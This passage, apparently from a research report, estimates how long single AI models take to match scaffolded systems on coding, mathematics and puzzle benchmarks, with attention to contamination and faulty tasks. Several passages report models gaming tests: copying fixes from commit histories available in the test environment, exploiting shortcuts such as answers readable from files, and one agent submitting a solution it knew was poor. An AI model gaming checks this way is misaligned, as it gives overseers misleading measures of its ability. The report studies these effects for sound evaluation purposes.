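which is the same as before. With 82 impossible problems out of 500, a 10-point advantage would become 8.4 points and a gain of 2 points a month would become 1.7, and the lag would still be five months.

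The faults stop cancelling out near the ceiling, as with MedQA's flawed questions. If all 82 problems were impossible and the other 418 were sound, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The faults also stop cancelling out when only one system has memorized the function names missing from the descriptions. Contamination then raises that system's score on a strict test, because it can supply the names from memory.

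OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, partly because OpenAI's contamination probe found fewer and milder cases there. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents and a researcher judged 200 of those broken, while panels of five engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

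| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public part) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed in depth | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 flagged by a filter |
| Tasks judged faulty | about 82 | 200 or 249 |
| Share of the whole benchmark | at least 16% | 27% or 34% |
| Rise in the best score | 74.9% to 80.9% in 6 months | 23.3% to 80.3% in 8 months |
| Effect of 6 points of inflation on the lag | 6 months | less than 1 month |

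The last row follows from the rates of progress, which are about 1 point a month on Verified and 7 on Pro. Contamination affects the measured lag less when models are improving quickly, although some of the rise on Pro may itself come from contamination.

The best score on Pro, 80.3%, is higher than the share of sound tasks. The best model solved about 587 tasks, but only 531 are sound by the lower count of faults and 482 by the higher one. It must therefore have passed at least 56 tasks that reviewers judged broken. Some of these passes were probably undeserved, because one of the four faults OpenAI lists is that some tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes. Others could reflect good guesses or memory. Faults in Pro can raise a score as well as cap it, and there is no reason to expect them to raise a scaffold's score and a later model's score equally.

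According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. These answers were available in the test environment, so a model could have used them even if its training data was clean.

Stronger agents are better at exploiting benchmark faults of this kind. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45 tasks that require an agent to reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code. It reported errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as an answer the agent could read from a file without running the code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reach the shortcuts. A later single model that finds them will match an old scaffold's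 score sooner than it should, even if it never saw the benchmark in training.

### Old and new mathematics problems

Comparing scores on old and newly written problems gives a more direct estimate of contamination. Researchers did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of new problems that imitate GSM8K. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) instead uses annual mathematics contests and usually tests models within days of each contest.

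One study compared models' scores on AIME 2024, which had been public for a year, with their scores on AIME 2025. One year's contest may be harder than the next, so the study used human contestants' scores to adjust for difficulty. If the score that put a person in the top 10% fell by one point between the two years, a model at that level should also fall by about one point. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 contest than this adjustment predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, scored about 40 points higher. The same comparison for HMMT, a less prominent contest, found a much smaller gap.

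If contamination inflated scores on only one side of a match by 10 to 20 points, the match would shift by 5 to 10 months, assuming scores rise 2 points a month. But each AIME has only 30 problems, so for a model that scores around 75%, the standard error of the difference between two contests is about 11 points. A 10-point discrepancy for one model could therefore easily be chance. Many models scoring above the line is weaker evidence of inflation than it seems, because they all answered the same 60 problems. The 2024 contest may have suited language models better than it suited people. The HMMT result is evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out.

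New problems can also resemble ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT 2025 problem. Most were easy, and the team concluded that they didn't affect the overall results.

The evidence is less consistent for proof-writing. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on contest problems from before its training cut-off than on later ones. All three models in the study did better on older International Mathematical Olympiad problems than on newer ones. Some regional contests showed no clear pattern or the opposite one, which suggests that differences in difficulty explain part of the gap.

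### Scaffolds that fit the test too well

The scaffold's score can be inflated even if its model has never seen the questions. As developers work on a fixed benchmark, they adjust prompts, tools, time limits and error handling in response to the failures they see. Nadgir and colleagues call this *benchmark-specific adaptation*. Some of these changes would help on any similar task, while others help only on that benchmark. The changes raise the threshold, so a later single model without such help takes longer to reach it.

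*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical safety, shows how contamination can enter through either the scaffold or the weights. The team had published 30% of its test cases and kept 70% private, then built two systems to exploit the published ones. One was Gemini 3.5 Flash with those cases and their expert recommendations in its prompt. The other was MedGemma, a small medical model, trained to memorise them. Both were nearly perfect on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones.

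The cheating in those systems was deliberate, and there is less evidence of serious overfitting in ordinary scaffolds. Nori and colleagues report no sign of it in Medprompt, which scored higher on set-aside questions than on the other questions in six of nine benchmarks. This check only tests for overfitting in the prompt design, because the set-aside questions were also public and GPT-4 could have seen them in training as easily as the rest.

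Nadgir and colleagues tried a larger change by writing 19 new tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics. Twelve agents averaged 94.0% on the corrected version of the old benchmark and 90.8% on the new tasks. With so few new tasks, the difference is too small to show overfitting. All twelve ran in Codex, a general coding harness, so the result is little evidence about scaffolds that developers built around one benchmark.

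### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy for contamination is to test on problems that appeared after the training cut-offs of both the single model and the model inside the scaffold. These problems stay uncontaminated only until the next generation of models trains on them. Contests also supply few problems a year, so the margins of error are wide.

Private test sets stay clean longer, but outsiders can't check the questions, and building a hard set is expensive. Balunovic and colleagues note that one such benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions. Private questions also leak when researchers send them to a company's model. *Benchmark Contamination* cites an estimate that people had exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces.

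Researchers can also change details in old problems, such as the numbers. Memorising the final answer then no longer helps a model, but memorising the method still does. *CoEval* (2026) generates new questions instead, and none of them shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with the public benchmarks the team checked. That rules out copying from those benchmarks, but a generated question can still closely resemble one in a model's training data.

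Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving models equal practice before the test, which requires suitable training data and models that the evaluator can train. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that comparisons on reasoning tasks depended heavily on which training data the evaluator chose. It proposes a method that needs no training set, but the evaluator must still update the model, which outsiders often can't do with proprietary systems.

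### Running the old scaffold on new problems

The most useful check when measuring a lag is to run both systems on both old and new problems. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Invented example | Old public problems | New problems | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scaffold | 70% | 66% | 4 points |
| Later single model | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Single model's lead | 0 points | −6 points | 6 points |

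Suppose the single model came out five months after the scaffold. It matches the scaffold on the old problems, so the measured lag is five months. On the new problems, however, it trails by 6 points. If single models gain 2 points a month, they need about three more months to catch up, which makes the corrected lag about eight months.

The 6-point difference between the two drops estimates c(single) − c(scaffold), the quantity in the formula for the error. It can't be used to estimate either term alone, because the scaffold's 4-point drop could come from harder problems, overfitting or contamination of its own model. The subtraction assumes that any change in difficulty affects both systems equally, so the new problems should resemble the old ones as closely as possible. If the scaffold had dropped further than the single model, the original measured lag would have been too long.

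CoEval used the same subtraction in an experiment with deliberate contamination. The team trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 public science questions. Its score on them rose from 62.5% to 100%, while its score on 100 fresh questions rose from 53% to 74%. Useful learning therefore accounted for 21 points of the gain on the memorised questions, and memory for the remaining 16 or so.

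Real comparisons need many more problems, because the estimate combines the sampling errors of four scores. Distinguishing a 6-point difference like the one in the example from zero at 95% confidence would take nearly 950 problems in each set, or about half that if the two systems' results on each problem had a correlation of 0.5. With 30 problems in each set, as in AIME, the margin of error would be about 34 points.

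Medprompt is one of the few scaffolds with scores in all four cells. When Nori and colleagues ran Medprompt and o1-preview on Japan's 2024 medical licensing exam, o1-preview's lead was almost as large as on MedQA. Contamination is therefore probably not why o1-preview matched Medprompt on MedQA, although the margins of error allow for an effect of several points.

The rerun was possible because GPT-4 Turbo was still available. Companies eventually retire their models, and after that nobody outside can run them, even if the scaffold's code is public. Putting a newer model into the old scaffold doesn't solve the problem, because it changes the system whose score set the threshold. Benchmark maintainers also stop testing models before the models are retired. MathArena drops a model from future contests once its developer releases a strictly better one, so the older model never gets a score on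 the new problems. Anyone who has kept the weights of an open-weight model can rerun a scaffold built on it. For a scaffold built on a proprietary model, someone has to run it on the new problems before the company withdraws the model.

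## How long were the lags in mathematics and abstract puzzles?

Few of the systems that set the best-known records in mathematics and abstract puzzles were rerun on new problems, so estimates of the lags depend on the scores and dates that developers and benchmark maintainers published at the time. The oldest record considered here dates from June 2022.

### Minerva's vote on MATH

Google trained Minerva, a family of language models, on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. It tested them on MATH, a benchmark whose test set has 5,000 high-school competition problems. According to *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the largest Minerva model, with 540 billion parameters, solved 33.6% of the problems when it gave one answer to each. A majority vote among 64 answers to each problem raised its score to 50.3%. Larger votes would have added little, because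 64 answers already gave 97% of the accuracy that the researchers got from very large samples.

On the MATH benchmark, voting raised the score more than using a larger model did. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 43.4% with a vote over 256 answers, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored 33.6% with a single answer. On the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, the same two systems were about level, at 63.5% and 63.9%.

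Single models passed 50.3% on MATH in 2023. Google's technical report on Gemini, published that December, gives 53.2% for Gemini Ultra and 52.9% for GPT-4 with one answer per problem. Both scores exceed 50.3% by more than the 2-point margin of error. The lag from Minerva to that report is 17 months. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, eight and a half months after Minerva. Microsoft researchers who tested an early version of GPT-4 that month measured only 42.5%. OpenAI revised the model during the year and the two teams used different prompts, so GPT-4 could have reached 50.3% at any point between March and December.

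GPT-4 also had the advantage of practice, since OpenAI's technical report says that the model's training data included MATH's separate set of training problems. The best score with a single answer rose by about 1.1 points a month between Minerva and Gemini Ultra, so each point that GPT-4 gained from practice shortened the lag by almost a month. Nobody has measured how many points it gained this way.

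### GPT-4o's programs and o3 on ARC-AGI-1

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent about six days building a scaffold for these puzzles around GPT-4o. As he describes in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, the model wrote around 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and revised some of them after seeing what they produced. The scaffold chose among the programs by checking which reproduced the example pairs.

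Greenblatt's 50% was on puzzles that anyone can download. ARC Prize reports that his method scored 43% on its semi-private set, which it keeps off the internet, with 2,048 programs per puzzle. The 7-point difference can't be attributed to the choice of puzzles alone, because he also used about a quarter as many programs on the semi-private set.

OpenAI previewed o3 on 20 December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two results on the semi-private set, one with six samples per puzzle and one with 1,024. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024) highlights the corresponding scores on the public set.

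| System | Public puzzles | Semi-private puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in Greenblatt's scaffold | 50% (about 8,000 programs) | 43% (2,048 programs) |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | 82.8% ($6,677 for 400) | 75.7% ($2,680 for 100) |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 91.5% | 87.5% |

The raw lag to the o3 preview is six months. However, even the cheaper run drew six samples per puzzle, so the preview result came from a scaffolded system. A single sample would probably still have beaten Greenblatt's 43%. Going from six samples to 1,024, about 7.4 doublings, raised the score by 11.8 points, or 1.6 points per doubling. At that rate, cutting six samples to one would lower the score by about 4 points. The drop could be larger, because the first few samples usually matter more than later ones, but it would have to reach 33 points to bring o3 down to Greenblatt's score.

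Outsiders could never run that version. When OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, it confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was different from the one ARC Prize had tested in December. ARC Prize found that the released o3 scored 53% on the semi-private puzzles at its medium reasoning setting, far below the preview but above Greenblatt's 43%. The lag between the dates when outsiders could first run each system is ten months.

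The ten-month estimate depends on comparing the two systems on the same puzzle set. Greenblatt's 50% on the public set would look nearly tied with o3's 53% on the semi-private set. On the semi-private set alone, o3 leads by 10 points, but this lead is also uncertain because the set has only 100 puzzles and the margin of error is about 14 points. Ten months is therefore the lag to a first crossing and would not meet the stricter rule that requires a statistically significant lead.

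Practice is harder to correct for here. ARC Prize notes that OpenAI had trained the o3 preview model on the benchmark's public training puzzles. Greenblatt had used those puzzles too, but to refine his prompts and code rather than to train a model.

The threshold also rose before o3 appeared. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes an evolutionary search, built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that was meant to improve on Greenblatt's result and took first place. The released o3's 53% might not match that later record.

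### Sixteen days on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of puzzle with harder rules. According to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation reports state-of-the-art scores only on the semi-private and private sets, to reduce the risk of overfitting and contamination. That makes the sets easier to distinguish than they were for ARC-AGI-1.

On 3 February 2026, a system built by Johan Land scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at about $39 per puzzle. It used several commercial models and several ways of searching for each puzzle's rule. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes generators that work in text, in code, with images, or through extended deliberation. A language model then judges the candidates by comparing their complete reasoning instead of counting votes or giving each a numerical score. Several rules can fit the same few examples,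 so the judge has to decide which one is likely to also hold for the new grid.

Nine days later, on 12 February, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think beat Land's system, scoring 84.6% for about $14 per puzzle, roughly a third of the price. Deep Think counts as a scaffolded system because it works in parallel, so the nine days are a gap between two scaffolded systems.

The first ordinary-mode model to score above 72.9% seems to have been Gemini 3.1 Pro, released on 19 February. It is listed at 77.1% in There's An AI For That's compilation of developers' self-reported scores. That puts the lag at 16 days, the shortest in any of these cases.

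Google could not have trained a model on Land's method and released it in 16 days. Gemini 3.1 Pro must have been nearly finished when his result appeared, so it did not match his score by absorbing his scaffold. The lag was short because new models were released close together. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 69.2% on 5 February, two days after Land's record. Before that, the best model on the list was GPT-5.2 Pro at 54.2%, almost 19 points behind Land's score.

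The lag is longer if the lead must be statistically significant. The semi-private set has only 120 puzzles, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 4.2 points has a margin of error of about 11 points. The first ordinary-mode model on the list with a significant lead is GPT-5.5, which scored 85.0% on 23 April, 11 weeks after Land's system. The approximation L ≈ Δ/s gives a similar lag of 2.7 months, based on a gap of 18.7 points and a rise in top scores of about 7 points a month between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5.

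An earlier record on the same benchmark shows a similar pattern. ARC Prize (2025) singled out refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly improves its own answers, as that year's development on its benchmark. According to IntuitionLabs, one such system, from the company Poetiq, scored 54%, which ARC Prize verified on 5 December 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro narrowly passed it six days later. If GPT-5.2 Pro samples in parallel, as OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Pro does, it does not count as a single model, and the first single model to pass Poetiq was Claude Opus 4.6, two months after the record. Its 15-point lead exceeds the 12-point margin, so the lag is then two months under either rule.

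### Two scores on one day on ARC-AGI-3

Single models have had more trouble with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories.

The 99.9% run cost $18,817 and the 62.7% run cost $26,098, according to ARC Prize, so extra spending doesn't explain the difference. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. A model that loses its earlier thoughts apparently has to use much of its effort working them out again. The harness mattered far more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter and 35.2% in the Standard harness.

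Both harnesses run the same model, so the 37-point difference is a gap in scores, and the shared date doesn't mean the lag is zero. A lag can be measured only by using the adapter score as the threshold and dating the first model to reach it in the Standard harness.

That had not happened three months later. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results the foundation released on 4 December, gives these scores for later models.

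| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The gap for OpenAI's models narrowed from 37 points to 30, entirely because the Standard score rose. The adapter score had almost no room to rise. The best Standard score from any company gained 18.5 points in the 68 days between Astra's launch and Claude Fable 5.2's. At that rate, it would reach 99.9% in mid-January 2027, a little over four months after Astra. Progress usually slows near a benchmark's maximum, so it will probably get there later.

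ARC Prize's *Results* can easily lead readers to a false match because its leaderboard puts ARC-AGI-3 scores from different harnesses in a single column. GPT-6's 99.95% comes from the adapter, while Claude Opus 5's 30.16% comes from the Standard harness. A date taken from that column could therefore mark a change of harness rather than an improvement in models.

An older model, Claude Opus 5, achieved perfect or near-perfect scores with more elaborate harnesses. Nvidia's researchers reported 100% in August 2026, before Astra's launch, and Strands Agents reported 99.95% after it. The Strands harness let the model search a log of the whole game and write scripts to analyse it. Outside developers normally have only the public games to work with, so these results don't set a threshold for the semi-private ones. But they suggest that Opus 5 already had most of the ability the games require and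 lacked a way to keep track of what it had seen.

### Silver and gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems a year, each worth 7 points, and requires full proofs. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of that year's problems. Their 28 points would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold.

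AlphaProof combines a language model with a search over proof steps written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People first translated the problems into Lean. AlphaProof then generated variations of each problem and trained on them during the contest until it found a proof. Some problems took it up to three days, while human contestants have two 4.5-hour sessions.

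A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced scores of 35 points on the 2025 problems, enough for gold. Their models read the problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limits. The lag between announcements was 12 months.

The 2025 contest appears to have been easier than the 2024 one, since the gold-medal line rose from 29 points to 35 while about a tenth of contestants won gold each year. The 2025 models scored 7 points more than AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had in 2024, but they did only slightly better relative to human contestants. They scored exactly at the gold line, which the older systems had missed by one point. They also clearly needed less time and less human help.

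Neither 2025 result clearly came from a single model. Google's came from an advanced version of Deep Think, which counts as a scaffold. OpenAI credited new reinforcement-learning methods and more computation at answer time, but did not say in its announcement whether that computation went into one long run or many. The case resembles o1-ioi and o3, where a simpler scaffold replaced a complicated one.

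The lag was longer than 12 months for models that outsiders could use. The MathArena team tested released models on the 2025 problems within days of the contest. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 13 of 42 points, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal, even though the team generated 32 solutions to each problem and had the model pick one. That August, Google released a faster version of Deep Think, which the company said reached only bronze level.

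Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built a scaffold that solved five of the six problems with the same Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model writes a solution, tries to improve it and then acts as a verifier that lists errors. It corrects the errors and checks the proof again. The scaffold accepts a proof only after it passes five checks in a row, and starts over if the errors persist.

In their first version, Huang and Yang suggested a method, such as induction, for two of the problems. They later dropped these hints and got the same result with Gemini, and also when they replaced it with GPT-5 or Grok 4. The threshold is therefore unlikely to have depended on the hints or on one unusually suitable model.

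Whether the lag behind the pipeline was negative, short or long depends on which 2025 system counts as matching it. If OpenAI's 35-point system counts, the lag was negative, because OpenAI announced that score two days before Huang and Yang posted their paper. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, had not caught up. It got about 16 points on the same problems when it chose the best of 32 solutions. Solutions to all six problems were online within days of the contest, and any model trained after that may have seen them, so a later single run that solved five would be weak evidence of a match.

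A cleaner test would be to run the old pipeline, with Gemini 2.5 Pro inside it, on the 2026 olympiad problems and compare its score with those of single runs of models whose training ended before the contest. An olympiad has only six problems, so one proof changes the score by about 17 percentage points, and a reliable comparison would need problems from several olympiads.

### FrontierMath before and after its correction

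Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs the FrontierMath benchmark, whose hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. Epoch AI tests models in what amounts to a minimal tool loop. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes one conversation of up to a million tokens, in which the model can run Python code and submit one answer.

In May 2026, Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of cooperating agents, scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had earlier scored 19% in a single run, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, although server errors accounted for three of its wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September. On those figures, a single model overtook the agents within four months, with about twice their score.

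The two systems worked on different sets of problems. On 11 May, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The corrected Tier 4, released on 12 June, dropped seven problems and changed another 12, leaving 43. Two of these are public, and the other 41 count towards the score.

| | Original Tier 4 | Corrected Tier 4 |
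|---|---|---|
| Problems that count | 48 | 41 |
| AI co-mathematician | 48% (23 solved) | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 97.6% (40 solved) |

The errors probably lowered the co-mathematician's score. When Epoch corrected two Tier 4 problems that January, several models gained credit for one of them because the grader had been rejecting right answers. If all the corrected and removed problems were among the 48, the other 29 were sound. A system rarely gets credit for answering a faulty question, so most of the co-mathematician's 23 successes were probably among those 29, which would be a success rate of about 79%. At that rate on the corrected set, it would trail Astra by about 18 points, compared with 50 in the published scores.

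The co-mathematician could have scored at most 35 out of 41 (85%) on the corrected set, if all 23 of its successes were on unchanged problems and it would have solved all 12 changed ones. Astra solved 40, so barring luck in a particular run, it had passed the co-mathematician by September. Four months is therefore a sound upper bound on the lag.

The first match probably came much earlier. In June, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 led the corrected set with 88%, or 36 of 41 problems. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June, about a month after Google's result. Its score is one problem more than the co-mathematician could have solved under the generous assumption and about four more than the co-mathematician's likely score. This evidence is weaker than Epoch's because Digital Applied is a marketing agency and a lead of four problems is within the margin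 of error. Fable 5 therefore counts as the first match under the first-crossing rule, while Astra, which is 18 points ahead, passes the stricter test.

Luck can easily change the result of a single run by a problem or two. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that when Epoch ran GPT-5 Pro twice on the original set, the model solved six problems each time, but not the same six. It solved eight problems in at least one of the two runs, so its score was 13% with one attempt and 17% with two.

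OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems can't explain how Astra overtook the co-mathematician. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48, but Epoch AI withholds the other 20 from it. Even if all seven of the removed problems came from those 20, 13 would remain in the corrected set. Astra missed only one problem altogether, so it would still have solved at least 12 of those 13. GPT-5 Pro's results are further evidence against contamination, since five of the eight problems it solved were among the withheld 20.

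### The lags side by side

In the table, the raw lag is the one that the best-known dates and scores suggest.

| Scaffolded record | Raw lag | Corrections that apply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva, vote of 64 (MATH, 50.3%) | 17 months | GPT-4's earlier release; its practice on MATH's training problems | Bounds: 8.5 to 17 months, before any correction for practice |
| Greenblatt's GPT-4o scaffold (ARC-AGI-1, 43% semi-private) | 6 months | o3 preview used six samples and never went on release | Point estimate: 10 months, with a wide margin on the scores |
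| Poetiq (ARC-AGI-2, 54%) | 6 days | GPT-5.2 Pro probably samples in parallel | Point estimate: 2 months |
| Land's multi-model system (ARC-AGI-2, 72.9%) | 9 days | Deep Think is a scaffold; small lead for the first single model | Point estimate: 16 days to a first crossing, 11 weeks to a significant lead |
| GPT-6 Astra with Provider Adapter (ARC-AGI-3, 99.9%) | None; both scores on one day | The difference is between harnesses | Bound: more than 3 months if the Standard harness must reach 99.9% |
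| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (IMO 2024, 28 points) | 12 months | Different problems; parallel sampling in at least one 2025 system | Undetermined for announced systems; more than 12 months for released models |
| Huang and Yang's pipeline (IMO 2025, five of six problems) | Slightly negative | OpenAI's model was unreleased; solutions now public | Undetermined |
| AI co-mathematician (FrontierMath Tier 4, 48%) | 4 months | Corrected problem set; an earlier model may have matched | Bound: at most 4 months, and probably about 1 to a first crossing |

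## How long are the lags for agents that use tools?

A model can't repair software or look up facts online without a loop to carry out its actions, so this section compares an elaborate scaffold with a minimal tool loop. Even a minimal loop needs some engineering. The core of mini-SWE-agent is about a hundred lines long, but Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, estimates that the whole program is about 9,000 lines.

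A lag can also appear to end because someone improved the loop while the models stayed the same. SWE-bench warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent aren't necessarily comparable, because version 1 extracts commands from the model's text and version 2 has the model issue them as tool calls. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its own SWE-bench scaffold in February 2026.

### The best agents against a basic loop

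AISI found in its December 2025 report on AI trends that new models in a basic loop had not matched the previous generation's best agent on SWE-bench, so the lag lasted more than one generation. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4.5 six months after that. For Anthropic's models, a lag of more than one generation would therefore have meant more than three to six months.

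Scaffolds made the most difference in late 2024, when they gave what AISI calls "an almost 40% increase in average success rate". The wording suggests a relative increase, not 40 percentage points, and a rough calculation supports this. The best agents scored about 65% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2025. A relative gain of 40% implies that the basic loop scored about 46%, while a gain of 40 points implies about 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent the following month, which is much closer to 46%, so the gap was probably nearer 20 points than 40.

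The gap has since shown signs of closing, but AISI cautions that saturation or the time it takes to build scaffolds may explain that.

The best agent's score also benefited from selection. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 133 entries from 59 approaches on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard by 18 September 2025. The highest score probably includes some luck, which widens the gap between the best agent and a single basic loop and lengthens the measured lag.

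### Claude Code and Codex in METR's test

In February 2026, METR tested whether the harnesses that AI companies build for programmers beat its own scaffolds. It measured each system's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in its own plain ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in METR's more elaborate scaffold, Triframe.

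Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of resampled versions of the data, about what we would expect if the two were equally good, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

A harness that uses more tokens might have exhausted its budget, so METR reran Claude Code with Opus 4.5, raising the budget from 8 million tokens to 32 million. The preliminary horizon barely changed. METR also read transcripts of tasks on which the company harnesses did much worse, and corrected cases where the scoring code had rejected right answers because of stray spaces or line breaks.

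Some failures came from behaviour that makes sense when a user is present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan, but submitted it anyway. METR thinks that small changes, such as prompts not to give up early, could moderately improve both harnesses. A version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might also gain more from it, although METR doubts that its horizon would more than double.

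These results don't contradict AISI's, because the two organisations compared different things.

| | AISI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench | METR's own task suite |
| Measure | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
| Elaborate side | Best outside scaffold of each period | Claude Code, Codex |
| Baseline | Simple ReAct loop | ReAct for Opus 4.5, Triframe for GPT-5 |
| Period | Models up to October 2025 | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 only |

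Leaderboard scaffolds often make several attempts at a problem and select one. Codex is a single loop with a better file editor, and Claude Code is a single loop that can call helpers, so neither can be used to test the value of selection. In the GPT-5 comparison, Triframe was more elaborate than the company harness and came out ahead in about 85% of the samples. This suggests that the added complexity helped, but the result was not significant. Leaderboard builders had also tuned their scaffolds on SWE-bench for many months, while Anthropic and OpenAI had built theirs for other work.

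The closest SWE-bench counterpart to METR's test comes from the benchmarking firm Vals AI. Its SWE-bench table includes results for two models in both mini-SWE-agent and their developer's harness.

| Model | Harness | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
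| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |

Both models scored higher in the minimal loop. Opus 4.8's 2.8-point difference is within its 4-point margin of error, but GPT-5.5's 6.2-point difference exceeds its 5-point margin. The other harness therefore showed no gain over the minimal loop for a later model to match. The minimal loop also cost two to three times as much per task, so these figures don't show which harness is better at equal cost.

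### A worked lag on SWE-bench Verified

On 21 January 2025, the software company Weights & Biases announced that its agent, built around OpenAI's o1, had solved 64.6% of SWE-bench Verified and taken first place. Its scaffold used a second model, GPT-4o, to compress the history of the agent's actions. o1 sometimes got the order of events wrong and might report that a test still failed when it had not rerun the test, so the scaffold let it register commands to run automatically after every edit. Five copies of the agent worked on each problem in parallel, and a selection step then chose one result, with o1 breaking ties.

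Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in mini-SWE-agent, fell almost 12 points short of that score in February. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google introduced in March, scored only 54.4% in Vals AI's SWE-bench results. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May, scored 64.9%, which gives a lag of four months.

SWE-agent's 63.2% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was therefore not the first score at that level. Measured from January, the lag is at least four months rather than three.

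May 2025 is the better date for what Sonnet 4 could do, because a programmer could have written a loop similar to mini-SWE-agent as soon as the model came out. There is also a case for counting from January to July, which gives a longer lag of six months, because SWE-bench dates mini-SWE-agent's own 65% result to July 2025 and nobody could have run that exact program with Sonnet 4 in May.

Sonnet 4 led by only 0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so it counts as a match only under the first-crossing rule. A model would need about 70.4% to be significantly ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 just missed that with 70.0% in Vals AI's tests, and Gemini 3 Pro passed it with 76.4% in November 2025, which makes the lag ten months under the stricter rule.

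Two later records show how much the lag varies, even on one benchmark with one loop. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* (2025) reports 65.4% on 31 March, again from a system that combined several candidate solutions. Sonnet 4 missed that score by half a point. Anthropic released the stronger Claude Opus 4 on the same day as Sonnet 4, and SWE-bench (2025) reported in August that Opus 4 was still unbeaten in mini-SWE-agent. If Opus 4 passed 65.4%, the lag was two months. If it didn't, the lag was just over four months, ending in August when GPT-5 scored 69.0% in Vals AI's tests.

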